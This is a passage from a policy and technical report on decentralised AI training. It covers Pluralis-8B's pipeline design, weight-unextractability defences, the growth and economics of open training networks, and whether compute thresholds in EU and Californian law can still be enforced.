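Programs called trainers route the text through the pipeline. A trainer holds no weights and needs no GPU. It sends a passage to one machine in the first stage, receives the activations and forwards them to a machine in the second, and so on. It gives faster machines more work and skips those that don't respond. Each trainer handles one passage at a time, so it took 745 of them to keep the pipeline full.

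The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for the theoretical speed of the chips, that was 63% of the rate at which a cluster of H100s trains Llama 3.1 8B. This is a good result for scattered machines, but the comparison leaves out the cost of running the trainers and any loss of quality from compression. Avraham and colleagues don't say how much the run cost.

Latency limited the contributors more than bandwidth did. Machines with latency below 20 milliseconds processed an average of 98 batches per minute, while those with 60 to 80 milliseconds processed 58. Bandwidth above the required 200 Mbps made no difference. The machines with the lowest latency were also more likely to have an L40S, the card that performed best in this run, so latency explains only part of the gap.

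### Failures and newcomers

Each middle stage had about 16 replicas, which also had to stay synchronised. Each replica took its own optimiser steps, and every 20 steps the replicas averaged 5% of their weights, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. The averaging ran in the background while training continued, and each replica then added the resulting correction to its current weight. For example, if a weight was 0.50 when averaging began, the average was 0.46, and local training had meanwhile moved the weight to 0.53, the new value was 0.53 + (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.49, which preserved the 0.03 gained in local training.

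Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. A newcomer downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date by the time it arrived. For the next 400 steps, the newcomer received averaged weights but did no training. For another 100 steps, it processed text to build up AdamW's running averages, but its weights still didn't count towards the shared average. At about 50 seconds per step, catching up took nearly seven hours. Newcomers caused no noticeable jumps in the loss, but the long wait made short contributions nearly worthless.

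When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of replicas completed the averaging. The software therefore removes any machine that fails two out of three rounds. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, because losing a machine with that job would have affected the whole stage.

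Agora uses a central service, the Authorizer, to check each newcomer's hardware, connection and software, and to try to reject altered versions of the program. Contributors have full control of their own machines, so a skilled attacker might get past this check, and Agora has no equivalent of Gauntlet's scoring. The published tests cover machine failures but not machines that deliberately send harmful updates.

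### Weights that nobody can collect

Contributors who stayed in one stage never had the full weights, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and could have assembled the model at any time. The claim by Avraham and colleagues that no single party ever possesses the full weights was therefore not true of Pluralis. They acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

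In a network that let contributors into every stage, someone could also leave and rejoin until they had copied them all. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a defence, also developed at Pluralis. Neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. With single numbers in place of matrices, it works like this:

| | Stage A multiplies by | Stage B multiplies by | Result |
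| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| After a change by a factor of 2 | 12 | 0.25 | 3 |
| After a change by a factor of 5 | 60 | 0.05 | 3 |

The model always gives the same result, but an attacker who combines the first copy of A with the last copy of B gets 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. To correct the mismatch, the attacker would need to know the total factor of 10. In a real model, each factor is a large random matrix, which the machines discard after use.

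In tests on two models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left perplexity practically the same and added 1.6% to training time. Attackers who tried to repair mismatched stages by further training needed at least 60% of the text needed to train from scratch.

The defence works only against an attacker with a small share of the network. Suppose a model has 32 stages, with 100 replicas of each, and the network has 4,000 machines. By Long and colleagues' approximate formulas, an attacker with 4 machines who keeps rejoining would probably collect every stage after about 10 rounds if the weights never changed. If the weights changed every 30 seconds for five weeks, the attacker's chance of collecting a matching set would be about 2 in a trillion. But an attacker with 400 machines would hold about 10 replicas of every stage at once, so changing the weights would not help.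 A model with only seven stages is even easier to collect. If the network assigned stages at random, an attacker would need about 18 machines on average to cover all seven.

Avraham and colleagues present this defence as an extension of Agora and don't include it in their account of the Pluralis-8B run. It may be difficult to combine with subspace compression, because every machine in a compressed pipeline stores the same table of starting vectors, which an attacker might use as a reference point to work out the accumulated changes.

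### Control and withdrawal

Long and colleagues' motive is economic. If nobody can copy the model, users have to pay the network for access, and the network can share the income among the people who trained it. The code and training data can still be public. Pluralis calls this approach Protocol Learning.

An unextractable model would be easier to withdraw than one with published weights. Anyone who has downloaded Covenant-72B can keep running it, whatever its developers or a government decide. An unextractable model needs at least one machine in the network for every stage, so it would stop working for everyone if all the holders of a single stage left without handing over their weights.

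Pluralis controls admission to Agora through the Authorizer, which issues credentials that expire, so it can exclude a participant by not renewing them. Pluralis also controlled the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B and could have stopped the run by switching them off. In a network without such an operator, no single party could withdraw the model. Outside researchers could send the model questions, but they couldn't examine its weights without the cooperation of participants in every stage.

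## How much computing power open networks can gather

Open networks' methods for saving bandwidth would probably let them train much larger models than they have so far, but the networks lack chips. The largest completed open run, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest commercial run with a published estimate, and the gap has not clearly narrowed since the end of 2025. The world has enough AI chips for far bigger open runs, but a network has to persuade their owners to contribute them. At commercial rental prices, a frontier-scale run would cost about a billion dollars.

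### Room for larger models

In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI started from INTELLECT-1, whose replicas synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit numbers. Sending only a quarter as many numbers, at 4 bits each, would make each message 8 times smaller, so the same connections could support a model 8 times as large. With 8 times as much training text as well, training compute could grow 64-fold.

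Sending data while the chips work, as in Streaming DiLoCo, would allow a still larger run. INTELLECT-1's replicas computed for 38 minutes and then communicated for 7. For a model n times as large, Epoch AI assumed that communication takes n times as long and that the computing time between exchanges shrinks by a factor of n^0.7, because a larger model would train on more chips. The two times are equal when 38/n^0.7 = 7n, which gives n ≈ 2.7. Epoch AI rounded this down to a model twice as large, trained with 4 times the compute. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 10²² × 64 × 4), with some loss of quality.

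A shortage of chips can limit a training run before bandwidth does, as happened later with Covenant-72B. The model was 7 times as large as INTELLECT-1, and increasing the training text in proportion would have taken about 50 times the compute. The run used only 8 times as much compute because it had hardly any more text. Fewer contributors had joined than the organisers planned for.

### Growth since 2020

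Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training runs grew about 5 times a year. The largest commercial run it knew of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,700 times as much as Consilience. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 each year and close in about five and a half years (4^5.4 ≈ 1,700), in the middle of 2031. Epoch AI concluded that open networks were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

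The growth rate of 20 times a year depends on a tiny starting point. Dividing the compute of the 2025 runs by 600,000 gives a starting point of less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in under an hour. Larger projects have grown more slowly. Between INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the largest run rose 8-fold in 16 months, or about 5 times a year. Frontier runs grew at the same rate, and if both kept growing at that rate, open networks would never catch up.

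No larger completed run seems to have been announced by early December 2026. Counting up to that date, the record grew 8-fold in 25 months, or only 2.7-fold a year. A single big run could change this rate, since so few projects have set records.

The compute used to train frontier models is harder to measure, because companies rarely publish it. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, with about 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably larger. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days on 100,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies the GPUs as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. If the chips averaged 40% of a B200's maximum 16-bit speed, the run used 7 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,500 to 1,900 times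 as much as Covenant-72B.

Some leading models need far less compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B used. A reply points out that Anthropic was describing most of its 2026 models, so its most capable ones may have used more. To match Anthropic's models, an open project with 200 times the compute would also need equally good data and training methods.

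### Other claims to the record

Two projects have trained models with more parameters than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) claimed the record for DiLoCoX-107B, a 107-billion-parameter model it trained in July 2025 over 1 Gbps connections, using technology developed with China Mobile. But a model's parameter count doesn't show how much computing power went into training it, because a developer can stop training a large model after a few days.

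To train Orion-100B, the company Macrocosmos split the model across 48 separate A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in five US data centres. The run tested whether the system worked at that size, and Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the company stopped it for cost reasons after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Macrocosmos also runs Train at Home, where hobbyists contribute consumer machines, but Cruz describes it as a demonstration that needs further work before it can train a model like Orion at an acceptable speed.

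Covenant AI's successors on Bittensor had scheduled their trillion-parameter run for May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. By August they had released an 8.6-billion-parameter model developed through a contest. Contestants repeatedly tried to improve the current best model, and only 203 of 2,163 attempts replaced it, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The contest therefore didn't combine all participants' computing power as a shared run does. The model reportedly scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, but nobody has independently reproduced the result. The developers haven't documented the training text or whether it contained test questions.

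The Marin project, which develops its models in public, used donated chips for a larger run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion parameters per token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. That works out at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5 times Covenant-72B's compute. The chips came from the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, so one wealthy donor could supply several times as much compute as the largest open network had gathered. Pre-training was due to finish on 1 December 2026.

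### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To judge how far open networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at two older networks that had gathered far more hardware. In Folding@home, volunteers let their computers simulate proteins for medical research. The network peaked in 2020 at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 100 days at that speed would give:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is similar to the compute behind GPT-4, but only about a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's. The estimate is generous because the peak was temporary. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts the peak at only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and notes that the network's normal capacity was much lower. Using thousands of home machines would also bring the penalty for many replicas, unless the machines shared a model as in Pluralis-8B. However, chips have become much faster since 2020. About 6,000 H100s,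 each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would match the peak.

Bitcoin miners, who are paid in cryptocurrency, have built a far larger network. Epoch AI estimated its value from one mining company's figures. Each exahash per second of mining capacity costs about $19 million in machines and $11 million in infrastructure, and the network had 943 exahashes per second, worth about $28 billion. The same money would buy a data centre of roughly a gigawatt, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much money a cryptocurrency can attract.

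Long compares electricity instead. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. This comparison makes Bitcoin look more impressive than it should, because its equipment is much cheaper per gigawatt. Mining equipment costs about $2 billion per gigawatt by the mining company's figures, while Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's New Carlisle site, which cost $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, imply about $32 billion per gigawatt for AI computing.

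The next table converts these sizes into the number of H100s running for 100 days, each at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum. It assumes a rent of $3 per chip-hour, the middle of the range that Infobae uses for GPT-6 Astra.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 140 | $1 million |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 | $44 million |
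| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | $1 billion |
| Hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ | 870,000 | $6.3 billion |

Epoch AI concluded that open networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that their training runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 if they also lasted longer. It estimated that growth could continue at its current pace for 3 to 6 years. But if runs grew 20-fold each year, they would be 50 times larger after 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger after 2.8 years. The 3-to-6-year estimate fits better with the slower growth since INTELLECT-1.

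One of Epoch AI's figures overstates how fast existing networks train. Epoch AI put the speed of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The finished run averaged only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second (4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 91 days), about 5,000 times slower than the data centre. The higher figure may describe the hardware's theoretical capacity, since it is close to the combined theoretical 8-bit speed of all the chips whose owners submitted updates.

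### What contributors earn

To join Covenant-72B, contributors set up online storage for their updates and posted its location and a key for reading it on the blockchain, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*. Each contributor also needed an eight-B200 server, which Cruz says costs about $50 an hour to rent. At that rate, one server would cost roughly $109,000 over 91 days. The total for the 24 or so contributors who submitted updates in an average round would be about $2.7 million.

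BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that in December 2025 Bittensor halved the daily payout of its token, TAO, to 3,600. In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder sold about 37,000 TAO for $10.2 million, or $276 each. At that price the daily payout is worth about $1 million. Renting 24 servers costs about $29,000 a day, so contributors as a group would break even if they received about 3% of the payout. Individual contributors took a bigger risk because Gauntlet's payments were uneven.

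MPost's interview *Decentralized AI In Action* quotes the cryptocurrency investor Barry Silbert as saying that more than $100 million a year is available to participants in Bittensor's 128 projects. Payments on this scale could support a run much larger than Covenant-72B. They would cover the $44 million for a run with Folding@home's peak computing power if nearly half the money went to one project, but only a tenth of the cost of a run like Grok 4. Mark Basa, who runs a website that tracks these projects, says in the interview that some have received millions and built very little.

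Bittensor also limits each project to 192 contributors, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. To match the 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 Astra, each contributor would need about 520 chips, so the contributors would have to be data-centre companies.

The contest that replaced Covenant AI's training system concentrated payment even further. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, whoever had trained the current best model received the project's entire payout. This rewarded people for improving a model on their own and gave them no reason to pool their chips.

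### Idle hardware and cheap power

Supporters of open networks hope to avoid commercial rents by using hardware that people already own. Long, whose essay sets out the thinking behind Pluralis, argues that home devices need no special cooling and that small sites can use cheap electricity from sources such as surplus renewable power or landfill gas. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, puts facilities and cooling at around half of a data centre's total cost.

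Cheap power alone would save little on modern AI chips. By Infobae's figures, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws 140 kilowatts, and cooling and other systems add another 50%. That comes to 2.9 kilowatts per GPU, which costs 29 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is about a tenth of the assumed rent, most of which covers the chip and the building. Large buyers also get better prices. Cruz's $50 an hour for eight B200s is $6.25 per chip, about twice the rate Infobae assumes for OpenAI.

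Using older chips lowers the cost of joining, but it doesn't necessarily make training cheaper. Cruz points out that a full copy of Orion-100B needed 16 A100s at $1.25 each per hour, or $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B server. But the newer server was faster, and at the published speeds a dollar bought between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in both runs. Macrocosmos hopes to save more by using interruptible cloud chips, which providers discount by up to 90% because they can take them back at short notice. It has not yet trained a large model that way.

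The economic case is strongest for gaming GPUs that would otherwise sit idle, because their owners pay only for the extra electricity. In the Pluralis-8B run, each contributed machine did roughly 60 to 70 trillion useful operations per second, so about six of them would match an H100. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour six cards would cost about 40 cents an hour to run, far less than renting an H100. But matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take close to a million such machines running continuously, and Pluralis had about 60 contributed machines online at a time.

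Idle chips in data centres would be easier to use. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing worldwide at the end of 2025, so the 145,000 needed to match Grok 4 would be less than 1%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world total. But most of the rest is not free to use. Five large cloud and internet companies hold about 71% of AI computing power, and owners with spare chips can rent them out for dollars. Prime Intellect, which used to rely on contributed hardware, now has more than 6,000 paying customers for its computing and training services, according to SVDaily.

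Some people may accept less money to help build an open, publicly owned competitor to the big companies, which is Long's stated goal. He also argues that a model's quality matters more than the price of training it, because the best model attracts the most users and can recover its cost. That could justify expensive training if an open network gathered more compute than the largest companies, but the network would have to attract contributors before it had such a model to offer them.

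Meanwhile, the companies keep expanding. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracked had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 and 700,000 by September 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Infobae reports that Huang expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as GPT-6 Astra. An open network that kept the same share of the world's chips would grow too, but remain just as far behind.

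## Whether compute limits can still be enforced

The compute thresholds in EU and Californian law count all the computation used to train a model, so spreading the training run over many sites does not exempt it. But regulators may find such a run harder to notice, and each site may stay below a limit on single clusters. How much this matters depends largely on how low the limit is. Few organisations can gather enough chips for 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California. The strictest recent proposal would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 290 H100s can reach in 100 days.

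### What the legal texts count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can contest the presumption. The Act does not forbid training above the threshold.

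In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. If they expect to pass the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission assumes that developers reserve their computing power in advance. The organisers of an open network can't do that, because they don't know how many contributors will join. But they can still estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of text they intend to use.

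Measuring the total compute actually used may be harder. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that estimates must be accurate to within 30%. In the first large test of Covenant AI's Gauntlet system, the organisers could only estimate the amount of training text at 100 to 200 billion tokens, or about 33% either side of the midpoint.

It is also unclear whether the computation behind rejected updates counts toward the threshold. Developers must count the computation used to generate synthetic text that they later discard, but they can leave out failed experiments. In an average round of Covenant-72B's training, 44% more peers submitted updates than had their updates included. If the rejected peers did as much work as the others, counting their work would raise the total by 44%. That would not matter for a model far below the threshold, but it could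 push one just under the threshold over it.

California's SB 53 sets its model threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer applies afterwards, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A decentralised project could pass the compute threshold and still avoid the strictest duties, since even Prime Intellect's annualised revenue is only a little over $100 million.

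President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used both kinds of threshold. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Separately, anyone who possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

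- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data-centre links of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines.
- It could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order's wording still shows how a cluster threshold can fail. The speed condition applied only to links inside a data centre, so two sites would have counted as two clusters however fast the fibre between them. The condition also rested on the assumption that machines need fast links to train a model together, which methods like Decoupled DiLoCo have undermined.

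Suppose a company had split a training run the size of Grok 4's evenly between two sites. The whole run needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, so each site would have had about 72,500, below the order's cluster threshold. The company would still have had to report the model, because its training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the very largest runs, even splitting the work among many sites would not have kept every site below the cluster threshold. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites averages about 160,000 GPUs per site.

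A third rule in the order would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. It combined the two thresholds. Under the provisional definition, a model counted only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met all three conditions. A run divided between two smaller sites would have fallen outside this rule, however many operations it used in total. The thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 don't have this gap, since neither depends on where the chips are.

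A compute threshold for models still depends on someone knowing the total compute used in training. Pistillo and colleagues consider training compute a good legal measure partly because developers can estimate it beforehand and others can verify it afterwards. Scattered training mainly makes verification harder, because an inspector at one site sees only part of the run and several owners in several countries may hold the records.

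### Who answers for a model trained by strangers

It already matters who is responsible for Covenant-72B. The European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B took nearly five times that. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text, even if the model is free and open. These duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers outside the EU have the same duties.

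Under the Commission's guidelines, when many people or organisations develop a model for a group, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may sometimes be the group itself. The guidelines aren't legally binding and the provider is determined case by case, but every large open run so far has had an obvious coordinator, such as Covenant AI for Covenant-72B.

The answer is less obvious for a contest like the one that followed Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor, where contestants each try to improve the current best model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If 100 contestants each added 1% of the original compute, they would double the total, but none of them would come close to a third. A regulator would instead have to show that the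 contest's organisers were having the model developed for them.

SB 53 raises a different difficulty, because its drafters evidently had single companies in mind. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. Someone who runs one of 17 replicas has not used that much. The organiser did initiate the training, but could argue that the contributors used the computing power. A court might well reject this argument, since the organiser directs the work.

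Cluster thresholds avoid this problem because they apply to hardware. Under Order 14110, whoever acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report it, regardless of whose model it was training. In a network of strangers, the owner of a cluster is easier to identify than the developer of the model. But the owner of a site below the threshold has no duty to report it.

Even if regulators identify the right person, that person may be unable to stop the run. Kryś and colleagues worry about "shutdownability", the ability to halt the training or use of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Nobody can recall published weights, but running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, most of which are in data centres where the authorities can intervene. A network that trained and ran models without a central operator might prevent that intervention too. Kryś and colleagues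 note people in the field recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

Existing projects have not gone that far. A court order to Pluralis would probably have interrupted its run, and one to Cloudflare would have interrupted Covenant-72B's, at least for a while. Open networks are easy to find because they have to advertise for contributors, so detection is mainly a problem with private runs. However, it is harder to assign responsibility for a public run or shut it down.

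### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes going much further than current law. It would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, would fit under the cap, but DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the compute it allows.

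The two limits support each other. Sixteen H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unregistered cluster working alone poses little threat to the cap. Low-communication training weakens this arrangement by letting clusters work together.

Covenant-72B would have been legal under the cap, since it used about half of the permitted compute. But each contributor needed at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so all of them would have had to register. The organisers would have had to admit only registered contributors, ending the open admission that set the project apart. The machines in Pluralis-8B were each far below the registration limit, and the whole run used about 3% of the permitted compute.

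Registration would also affect people outside frontier AI. A university department with three connected eight-H100 servers would be over the limit. The next table compares the cap with the thresholds in existing or revoked rules. It assumes the same useful speed per chip and a rent of $3 per chip-hour.

| Limit | FLOP | H100s for 100 days | Rent | Covenant-72B's compute as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
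| Scher and colleagues' cap | 10²⁴ | 290 | $2 million | 48% |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $21 million | 4.8% |
| SB 53 and Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $210 million | 0.5% |

The compute used for the largest open run has grown about 2.7-fold a year since INTELLECT-1. At that rate, open runs would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in autumn 2027, the EU threshold in early 2030 and California's in 2032. A single well-funded project could easily make this forecast wrong.

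The cap would be much harder to enforce than the existing thresholds. At the end of 2025, the world had enough AI chips for more than 50,000 simultaneous runs of 290 H100s. Rahman's simulation, which extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 replicas, suggests that developers could exceed limits of this kind, but that the cost would rise steeply with scale.

### Few owners or many

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds will not last. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small companies until legislators raise it. But developers also learn to get more from the same compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those that first worried the legislators. Ball points out that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks only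 18 months after GPT-4's release.

Ball thought decentralised training added to the problem by making it harder for the state to see how much computing a developer uses in total. His example was a rule requiring data centres to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing for a large model. Anyone who wanted to avoid the check would then know how much they could rent from one provider. Ball did not expect OpenAI or other leading companies to avoid it, but he worried that someone else might, and that nearly everyone in AI had a reason to improve the methods that would make this possible.

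Soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, Ball acknowledged that nobody knew whether training would work across data centres with different owners or across different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since shown that a large model can train on many owners' servers, and Google has combined two generations of its chips in one run. These runs were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but they strengthen this part of Ball's argument.

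His point about splitting applies mainly to limits on single sites or single customers, because a model threshold already counts all the parts of a split training run together. His point about efficiency is a more serious objection to model thresholds, and it would hold even if all training stayed in one building. Legislators meant the vetoed California bill to cover the next generation of frontier models, but Ball thought it would probably not have covered OpenAI's first o1 models, which give better answers when they reason for longer.

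Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is an imprecise measure of risk. They recommend using a threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and updating it regularly. Under EU law, the Commission must already adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and can designate individual models below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions in the state's law by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers.

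Lennart Heim, a co-author of that article, and Konstantin Pilz gave Transformer a more direct reply to fears about scattered training. They said that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even counting those that would have to combine several sites. A government can track these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies keep records of their customers' use and network traffic, and could share them with the authorities. A developer working in secret would need a lot of money and scarce chips, and would have to build data centres and fibre links unnoticed.

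The argument about fibre is now somewhat weaker. Google's four-region run used existing links, so a moderately sized model can be trained over long distances without a conspicuous construction project. The argument about chips has held up better, since low-communication methods do not reduce the number of chips a run needs. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can quickly adopt any method that helps decentralised projects. They expect these companies to keep their lead, which would also mean that a few known owners continue to control the most capable models.

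Both sides may be right about different limits. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes tens of thousands of H100s running for months, and a regulator can watch nearly everyone who has that many. For 10²⁴ FLOP, renting the hardware costs about $2 million, which many companies, universities and wealthy individuals could pay. Heim and Pilz's reply is therefore convincing for thresholds like California's, but it gives much less support to a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

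Reinforcement learning could weaken the reply even for high thresholds. Transformer's report warns that such training may not depend on large sites or fast fibre. For INTELLECT-2, for example, contributors' machines did most of the computing. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning towards the total, but that doesn't help a regulator detect it. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that the effect was highly uncertain, because researchers still understood this kind of training less well.

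### Proposed remedies

Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and limits on clusters' memory as well as their computing power. Other proposals would have cloud companies check their customers, or would send inspectors to large sites. Most of these measures are meant to detect the people, money and chips behind a run, which a developer needs even if the hardware is scattered.

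A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Few companies make these chips, so registration could begin with the manufacturer. Owners would also have to report resales, and someone would have to check that the entries were true. Chips sold before the registry began would be missing at first, but if the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make up only 40% of it after one year and 16% after two.

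Even a complete registry would show only where the chips are. Two owners with identical entries might be training a model together or running separate online services. Gaming cards are also hard to register because shops sell them to ordinary customers. Pluralis-8B shows that such cards can contribute to a fairly large model, but tracking every buyer would be expensive and intrusive, and would add little computing power to the registry.

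Checks by cloud companies would help enforce compute limits on rented chips. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their payments and internet addresses. Kryś and colleagues think that providers could detect a divided training run from how much data their customers exchange and with which addresses. But each provider sees only its own part of the run, so providers would have to share information about their customers, including with competitors. Low-communication training also produces less traffic to detect. Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly, and that monitoring built into chips is still at an early stage.

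Rewards for whistleblowers don't require any knowledge of the hardware. A large run needs engineers, and any of them could report it. Besides money, they would need protection from retaliation and an authority able to check their claims. SB 53 relies partly on such reports, and from 2027 California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of them each year. Rewards are less useful if the team is small and loyal, or works in a country that ignores the rules. They could also attract false reports. In an open network, contributors may know only what the organisers publish about the project.

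Forensic accountants could look for spending on chips, electricity or rented servers that a company's declared business doesn't explain. This would work best for expensive runs, because an unexplained $210 million is hard to overlook, while $2 million is a small item in a large company's accounts. Getting access to the books can also take months of legal work, and it depends on other governments' cooperation if the company operates abroad.

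Under a memory-based threshold, owners would have to register a cluster if its chips had more than a certain amount of memory in total. A full training replica needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so memory limits the size of the model that a site can train by itself, however fast its chips are. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters. A regulator could therefore set the threshold to match the model size it was worried about.

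Pipeline parallelism weakens the link between memory and model size, because no machine has to hold the whole model. A memory limit would also cover many companies that don't train models. DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per number, so a company needs a lot of memory just to offer the model to its customers. Regulators would need to distinguish these companies from developers, or accept a register that includes many harmless sites.

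Inspectors could make that distinction by visiting sites, counting the chips and examining records of how they had been used. They would need a legal right of entry, technical training and, for sites abroad, an international agreement. The number of visits would depend heavily on the threshold. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could have supplied at most 157 sites at the 100,000-chip level in Order 14110, or nearly a million clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. The true number of clusters would be much lower, since five companies hold about 71% of the computing power, much of it in large data centres. But the remaining 29% would be enough for more than 280,000 clusters of the minimum size, so inspectors could visit only a small sample and would have to rely on registries and tips to choose it.

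## Whether chip export controls still bind

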